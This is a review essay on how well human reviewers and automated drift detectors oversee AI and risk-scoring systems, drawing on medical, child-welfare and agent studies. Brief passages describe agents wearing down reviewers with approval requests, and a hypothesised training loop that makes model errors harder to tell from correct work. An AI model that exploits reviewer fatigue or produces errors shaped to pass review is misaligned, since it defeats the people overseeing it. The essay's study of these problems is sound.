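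In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. He randomly varied whether they received an algorithm's recommendations and how good those were. Recruiters with the better algorithm were less accurate than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. More experienced recruiters drove the effect, which suggests that expertise does not protect against it. However, the experiment only compared better and worse algorithms and did not test what happens when a good one starts to fail partway through.

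Skill fades more slowly than attention, and rest doesn't restore it. Bainbridge argued that operators keep their skills by using them, so someone who has only monitored a process for years may be out of practice when they have to run it by hand. The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four clinics began using an AI tool that alerts doctors to precancerous growths. According to *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, by the software company Dovetail, the tool ran only on some days, so researchers could compare the AI-free days with the months before it arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), reported that doctors working without the tool found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

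The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it harms review even when everyone knows the model is broken. A hospital that switches off a failing tool has to rely on its doctors' unaided performance, which may have fallen by six points within months. New doctors could be even worse off, since they may never learn to do the job without the tool.

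### Reviewers of AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and after enough requests people stop reading what they approve. To check the agent properly, the user would also have to follow its plan, its choice of tools and its earlier actions, which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

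Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers train and evaluate these systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and confident, training will favour outputs that are easy to approve, whether or not they are right. The remaining errors would then look more like correct work, so reviewers' ability to tell the two apart (d′ in signal-detection terms) would fall over time. Conventional risk scores don't have this problem, because nobody trains them on their reviewers' approval.

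One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan, and that agents are improving too fast for people to form settled habits. A simpler reply for rare failures is that people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing it go wrong, so they learn very little from one that almost never does.

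### Medicine without a clinician's check

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the governance of medical AI to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. Price's *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024) had already found the same reliance on clinicians in 2022 guidance, since revised, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Under that guidance, software that merely informs a doctor escaped regulation as a device only if the doctor had enough information to evaluate the recommendation and the decision was not urgent. Price objects that this assumes doctors have the time, training and inclination to evaluate the recommendation, when many will just take the option at the top of the list.

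*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Price proposes testing AI systems as independent tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, then having experts audit random samples of their work. Part of the reason is access to care. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price points out that a tool that does an eye specialist's job loses its value if a specialist must confirm every answer. For a clinic without specialists, the realistic alternative to unsupervised AI is often no diagnosis.

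Tests before approval and random audits seem better suited to common errors than to rare ones. The tests can cover only conditions that developers know about, and a random audit of a few hundred cases would include few or no patients from a small group affected by the shift. Audits should do better with a change that affects most patients at once, if they are done often enough. But Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, calls the existing mechanisms for overseeing AI safety "deeply inadequate" and notes that even when a hospital notices a problem, it has no obvious way to tell others. However weak the clinician's check is, removing it before better monitoring exists would leave patients with less protection than they have now.

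### Failures that are hard to overlook

Defenders can reply that these experiments used subtle targets, while many of the failures they worry about are obvious. It doesn't take much vigilance to spot a score that rates every patient in the hospital as dying. The research on search partly supports them. According to *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, the current theory is that people still detect the most visible and most typical targets when targets are rare. The signal-detection model also supports them. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and misses and needless overrides count equally, raising d′ from 2 to 4 raises the share of errors caught from about 10% to about 80%, with only eight needless overrides in 10,000 outputs.

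Errors also stop being rare once a model has broken. Suppose a software fault raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 50% overnight. A reviewer with d′ = 2 who doesn't know this keeps the old threshold and still catches only a tenth of the errors. But they now override about 49 outputs per 1,000, up from one or two. That thirtyfold increase should make them suspicious, and if they adjust their threshold, they will catch 84% of the errors. On this view, a reviewer can be nearly useless for isolated errors but still valuable when the whole model fails.

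Both replies depend on how the failure looks to the reviewer. With a slow drift like EuroSCORE's, d′ is close to zero, and attackers try to keep it low. Even when errors are common, people may fail to draw the conclusion the arithmetic supports, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

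## The case for automated drift detection

Advocates of the third position in the debate treat distribution shift as a statistical problem, because a slow drift exists only as a difference between large groups of cases. They argue that organisations that pool cases should look for it with drift detectors, which are programs that test whether a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy have changed. A detector works just as well after a long period without drift. Advocates can accept that reviewers are careful and still argue that each one handles too few cases to notice a slow drift.

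### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model used to be right 90% of the time, and someone wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen. They check its answers against known outcomes and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, they need about this many cases:

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. Detecting a fall to 80% takes 69 cases. Detecting a fall to 88% takes about 1,470, because the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drop.

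A reviewer who checks ten cases in a session would expect one error before accuracy fell to 80% and two after. If they reported a problem whenever they found three or more errors, they would report one in 7% of sessions before the fall and only 32% after it. They could combine sessions, but reviewing 1,470 cases would take them 147 sessions. Thirty reviewers who pooled their results could review that many in five sessions each.

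A loss of accuracy can matter even when it looks small among one doctor's patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict sepsis in Boston intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Its AUROC fell by 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, that meant about one extra missed case. No doctor could tell from one missed case that the model was failing, but at the same rate a hospital would miss about 100 more cases in every 10,000 patients.

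Pooling data across patients doesn't help with cases like Meehl's broken leg, because a patient with a unique problem is a sample of one, however many other patients are in the database. The argument for detectors therefore applies only to changes that affect many cases, and isolated exceptions have to be caught by people, if anyone catches them.

### Comparing two groups of cases

A typical detector compares recent cases with a reference set from a time when the model worked well. The simplest detectors take one input at a time. Credit scorers use the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input into groups and compares the share of cases in each. If qᵢ is the share of reference cases in group i and pᵢ is the share of recent cases,

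PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Reference share (q) | Recent share (p) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 45 to 64 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |

The total is about 0.11, a minor shift by the rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI. Under that rule, a value below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 indicates a significant change.

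These cut-offs do not account for the number of cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work showing that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. So if an analyst sorts 50 patients into ten groups and compares them with a very large reference set, the PSI will average about 0.18 by chance. With 100,000 patients, a PSI of 0.001 would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

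Testing inputs one by one also misses changes in how they combine, and it does not work for images. For chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image into 512 numbers, then compared a reference group with a recent group using a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test scores how similar pairs of cases are, adds the average similarity within each group, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution. To judge whether the result is too large to be chance, the program shuffles the cases between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

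The same test works on a model's outputs. Kore and colleagues' classifier gives each X-ray 14 probabilities, one per finding, and a program can compare those instead of the images. This is well suited to detecting label shift, because a model will give high probabilities more often when a disease becomes more common. Neither version requires the patients' true diagnoses.

Once outcomes arrive, a program can measure calibration and accuracy directly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence case by case. If the chart is set up to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, each error adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to a running score, because errors are twice as likely after the fall. Each correct answer subtracts 0.12, but the score can't go below zero. The score stays low while the model is working, but after the fall it climbs by about 4.4 points per 100 cases until it crosses a limit.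 The method is good for detecting harm that accumulates slowly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions that statisticians have retrospectively applied a closely related method to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

### Setting the alarm

A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Designers therefore set alarm limits to control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 histories of a stable model for each chart and chose the limit that about 5% of them would cross.

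In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present a monitoring program with a guarantee that holds however long the program runs. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the model's average error since deployment and a cautious upper estimate of its original error. It raises an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the user chooses.

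The method needs some true outcomes, but it needs fewer because it combines them with another model's guesses. Suppose this second model guesses the outcomes of 1,000 recent cases, and judged by those guesses the deployed model is wrong 12% of the time. On 100 further cases with known outcomes, the error rate is 11% judged by the guesses but 15% judged by the true outcomes. The guesses give a figure four points too low, so the corrected estimate is 16%. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods with no true outcomes rest on assumptions about the model's calibration that are "difficult to validate".

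Their method averages errors over the whole period since deployment, so a long good record delays the alarm when a model suddenly gets worse. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of two points. Even if the program knew every week's error rate exactly, the average would take 25 weeks to reach 12%. A long good record also makes human reviewers less vigilant.

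A program that looks only at recent cases avoids this, but someone has to choose how many cases to include in that window. In tests on aerial and satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally made detection better but took longer to fill.

### Results from hospitals

Kore and colleagues had 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. Their detector eventually flagged the arrival of COVID-19 by comparing samples of 500 images from different months. So few patients came in at the start of the pandemic that the researchers sometimes had to widen the time window to find 500 images. Meanwhile, they reported, the changes were obvious to radiologists.

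They also created artificial shifts by adding extra patients of one kind. With samples of 4,000 images, the detector picked up a 40% increase in male patients, but with samples of 500 it missed even a 50% increase. Sensitivity also varied between groups. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the detector, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they worry that detectors may protect some groups of patients better than others.

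The largest hospital test, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector applied MMD to the model's outputs, so it didn't need data on which patients died. It found shifts between types of hospital, between age groups, and between patients who came from nursing homes and those who didn't. At one hospital, it also flagged changes in how often staff ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC dropped by 0.12 after these changes.

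This supports using detectors, since any one doctor could easily miss a change in ordering habits. The evidence from COVID-19 is weaker. The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data. It found one only in 14-day windows during April 2020, when Ontario was already in lockdown. The researchers had also chosen the detector's settings by experimenting on past data, which a hospital facing a new kind of shift can't do.

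Subasri and colleagues then let the detector trigger retraining, and report that this worked better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. An improvement is plausible, but the reported AUROC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance (0.5).

A newer test measures the effect of batch size more cleanly. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) compared 34 variables in batches of intensive-care patients from two hospitals. They set the alarm threshold using only the first hospital's data, then drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital.

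| Patients per batch | Batches from the second hospital that set off the alarm | Chance that a batch from the second hospital scored higher than one from the first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 82% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 200 | 11% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital set off a false alarm. With 100 patients, the scores already separated the two hospitals perfectly, but they were all below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught the shift with a fifth of the patients, so the cautious threshold caused the delay, not a lack of data. The test didn't examine whether a lower threshold would cause false alarms over a year of ordinary seasonal variation.

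Luis and colleagues tested a system for monitoring two commercial chest X-ray tools at two National Health Service trusts in Britain. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summaries, so hospitals can pool evidence without sharing patient records. At one trust, the system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had real problems such as poor positioning. It also detected changes in how often the tools reported four findings. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts and didn't correct for their number.

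The system also tracked the reviewers. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' outputs over ten sessions of 18 cases. At one trust, their fitted rate of agreement rose from about 70% to 83%. This could reflect growing automation bias or justified confidence, which can't be distinguished without the true diagnoses. The researchers had also hoped to analyse inputs and outputs at this trust, but the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they requested it.

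### Alarms about harmless changes

A change in the data does not always make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 16 detection methods on 14 shifts, in batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven shifts did. One method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), flagged most batches from each harmful shift, but it also flagged every batch from five of the seven harmless shifts. In one of those five, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

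Their own method briefly tries to retrain part of the model to contradict its earlier answers on the new batch while still getting a set of known cases right. This is easier when the new cases don't resemble the known ones. The better of its two versions caught at least 99% of batches from six of the seven harmful shifts. On harmless shifts, it avoided false alarms much more often than MMD, but it still flagged every batch from two of them.

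Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, and the monitor can't locate that region without outcomes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), other recent methods train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. That may help, but the second model can also fail on unfamiliar data.

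False alarms leave staff searching for rare failures among many harmless signals, a task people did badly in the experiments on vigilance and visual search. Suppose a hospital runs 50 models, tests each one monthly at a 5% false-alarm rate, and two of them fail during the year. Staff will receive about 30 false alarms and perhaps two true ones. That is still far fewer than thousands of individual outputs, so staff can give each alarm proper attention.

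It also isn't always clear whether a shift is harmless. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for three conditions at two German hospitals. At one, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The AUROC barely moved, and a standard analysis of the benefits and harms of acting on the alerts showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that the model was as useful as before, but nurses might disagree, because they had to answer 45% more alerts for the same number of sepsis cases.

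### Changes that a detector can't find

A test that doesn't use outcomes cannot detect pure concept drift. The inputs have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's outputs, because they depend only on the inputs. Such a detector will raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. Afdideh and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both say that their detectors cannot detect concept drift.

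The remedy is to wait for outcomes, but label delay can make the wait very long. A hospital that sees ten relevant cases a day would need about a week to collect the 69 cases required to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. If confirmed diagnoses take another eight weeks, as the slowest did in Kopanitsa's systems, the alarm comes after about nine weeks, when a first wave of infections may already be over.

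When outcomes do arrive, the model's predictions may have changed them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and staff respond with treatment that prevents half the cases. Only 15 patients fall ill, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. Retraining it on these records would lower its estimates for similar patients, even though their risk without treatment is still 30%. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops like this among the risks of regular updating. Lenders have a related problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

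Statistics about accuracy can mislead too. In Southampton, Duckworth and colleagues found that their model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826 during the first wave of COVID-19. There was no clear drop in the first few weeks, although patients' behaviour had already changed. The model's average precision, which depends on how many of the patients it flags are really admitted, went up even though the model hadn't improved, because patients with minor injuries had stopped coming in and more of those who remained needed a bed.

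Kore and colleagues describe a similar way for an audit to become outdated. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and auditors check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients. They will report 91% accuracy even if 90% of the hospital's patients are now women, which would make the true figure 81%. A detector that tracks the mix of patients would easily catch this change, which is a good reason to run one alongside audits.

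A detector also responds only to what its designers chose to measure. Afdideh and colleagues test each variable separately, so a change in how two variables relate to each other can pass unnoticed. Changes that affect only a small group of patients are a harder problem. If a new scanner ruins the predictions for 1% of patients, a window of 1,000 patients contains ten of them, about as many as one reviewer sees in a session. A reviewer who works next to the scanner might well notice the problem first.

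### After the alarm

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not why. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. A fault needs a repair, while a new population may need a new model. They propose reproducing each kind of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much it reduces the model's performance. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

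More automation can add another possible cause of drift. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* considers hospitals that use a second AI to grade the first one's work, with clinicians checking a random sample. If clinicians start to disagree with the grader more often, the grader, the clinical system or the patients may have changed. People have to investigate the cause, and they have to be careful about switching off the grader, because it may be blocking unsafe outputs.

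According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their models after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't fill this gap, because a model's gradual decline is not a reportable event.

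Besides interpreting alarms, people supply the readings that detectors need to check an AI's accuracy. In radiology, the usual check is to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* observes that hospitals lose this check if a tool reports normal X-rays by itself, because radiologists no longer report on them. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. To notice a rise in wrong calls from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to sample about 390 X-rays, according to the sample-size formula. That is a modest amount of reading for a busy department, and far less than confirming every normal result.

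## Whether reviewers catch individual wrong outputs

A drift detector compares groups of cases, so it can't show whether an individual score is wrong. If a model makes an isolated error, the person reading the output is usually the last one who can stop it. One good record of professionals receiving wrong scores at work supports the case for human review. More studies support the sceptics, most of them experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

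### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the case gets a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

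A software fault made some of these scores wrong. The database queries that fetched the models' inputs sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. Most scores were still correct or close to it. The county eventually found and disclosed the fault, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, study how workers had responded. They recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the one shown to the worker. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

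Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, these rates would have been equal. They also investigated cases that should have had a mandatory flag about equally often whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the fault had taken more than 12 points off the removal score.

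Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later repeated the analysis with regression models and confirmed that workers avoided most errors when scores were too low, but found "a slight tendency of automation bias" in the flagged cases.

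The fault did not affect the workers' other sources of information. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the family's true history. Many had done the job before the score existed and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

### Correcting a score without noticing that it is wrong

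The workers' decisions followed the recalculated score more closely than the displayed one, but that doesn't prove the decisions were right, because the recalculated score is only the model's estimate with the right inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether social workers opened a case for the family after an investigation. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. That is encouraging, but opening a case is another professional's judgement, and the comparison excludes families whom nobody visited.

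The figures also don't show that anyone recognised a wrong score. A worker who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would still match the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score summarises the same records. So some of the apparent overrides may have come from workers who barely looked at the score. Workers can't all have ignored it, since the investigation rate for cases that met the standard for a mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. Most likely, workers gave the score some weight but relied more on their own reading of the case. This limits the damage in each case, but it doesn't alert anyone that the software is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped opening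 the records.

More recent evidence suggests that workers may give different scores different weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If the Allegheny workers did the same, the most impressive result comes from a range where the score had little influence, and the weakest comes from the flagged cases, where it had the most.

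De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where human errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's workers did the reverse, correcting low scores more reliably than high ones. Perhaps judges preferred shorter sentences and hotline workers preferred to investigate when in doubt, so each group mainly corrected the errors that went against its preference.

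### Wrong diagnoses planted by researchers

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Each clinician assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

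The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, the AI would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased. A hospital could accept that if errors were scattered and rare, but not if the model failed for most of its patients.

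One biased model predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, it might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Healthcare Dive reports that explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that the researchers had designed the bias to be obvious, so clinicians may find subtler biases even harder to spot.

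Training reviewers to evaluate AI output critically may not be enough to protect against its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors whose advice was free of errors.

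The adjusted difference of 14 points doesn't measure how much the wrong advice misled doctors. The comparison group had good advice and no group worked without any, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help on three cases. The doctors who received errors still made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors who received errors were right on about 62% of the other three. Some of those correct diagnoses must have come from doctors who never looked at the advice.

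In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients in 260 consultations. An AI listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. So a large share of what looks like automation bias may be doctors making the same mistake independently. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant in a study this small.

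### Doctors who saw the results of following the AI

In these experiments, nobody told the clinicians how their patients fared, so they had no chance to learn that the advice was bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave a different group of doctors that feedback. They recruited people online who said they were practising doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each doctor saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

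The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
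|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, compared with 3 of the other patients. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries in the "less sensitive" group. When Vinas and colleagues asked these doctors how reliable the AI's classification had been, the average answer was 3.65 out of 5, above neutral.

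Following the labels also kept the doctors from finding out that the labels were wrong. To learn whether a drug works, doctors have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover on their own. Real doctors have the same problem, because they rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

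Small samples partly excuse the doctors. In the first experiment, with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates could differ by 20 points by chance, so no single doctor could prove that the labels were worthless. But chance can't account for an average rating of 68 for a drug that did nothing.

Vinas and colleagues point out that the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history to consult, so trusting the AI may have been a sensible default. The researchers also hadn't told the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors follow bad advice on a ward, but it is better evidence that seeing outcomes, even immediately, may not be enough to correct a false belief. In practice, label delay would make it even harder for doctors to learn from outcomes.

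### Better averages with fewer corrections

Language models can do more to help reviewers than show them an answer, and this might make errors easier to find. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

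In the first kind of help, Anthropic's model Sonnet gave the rater three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Google's model Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, completed those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Shi and colleagues then looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong on its own.

| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller tasks from Gemini |
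|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| On questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised raters' overall accuracy by two points but cut their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by about two-fifths. In 1,000 questions, Gemini alone would get about 366 wrong. Raters without help would answer about 132 of those correctly, and raters with help about 80, a loss of 52. On the 634 questions Gemini got right, help raised the raters' accuracy by 11.5 points, a gain of about 73 correct answers. Raters with help would therefore score higher on a test of average accuracy, even though the help makes them worse at catching the model's errors.

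If the effects on each kind of question stayed the same, Gemini would stop helping overall once it was wrong on more than about 44% of questions. A badly broken model could easily be wrong more often than that.

Even without help, the raters correctly answered only about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 62.5% of all questions. If their errors were independent of Sonnet's, the two figures would be equal. Questions that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people, so a calculation that assumes independent errors will overstate how many of the model's errors reviewers can correct.

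Offering raters a choice of answers didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its two alternatives was right, raters rarely picked the right one. On questions about whether an AI was lying, they picked it 11% of the time when they chose from the list. Gemini often left raters little to do. On a set of questions about world cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller tasks.

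Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop in corrections. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering by themselves but not when assisting the raters, which probably made the help look worse there. But the drop also appeared in a more practical task. Human answers identified 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

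### Intensive-care doctors who stopped most unsafe doses

The best experimental result for human review comes from a mock intensive-care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor could examine a mannequin, read the chart and watch a monitor before choosing doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors saw an AI's recommended doses only after choosing their own. They could then revise their choices, and they said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.

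Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors would have stopped 83% of those, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A researcher playing a nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the dangerous recommendations, and only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it.

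These errors were easy to recognise. One was a much higher dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other specialists who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues tracked where 19 of the doctors looked and found that they spent longer on the AI's screen when a dose was dangerous. They did not look at its explanations any more than usual or go back to the patient's chart, so it seems that the dose itself looked wrong to them.

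Rejecting a recommendation didn't entirely remove its influence. After seeing a dangerous recommendation, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Much of that change came from doctors who also asked for help, so in a real hospital a senior colleague might have reversed it.

### Information, plausibility and order

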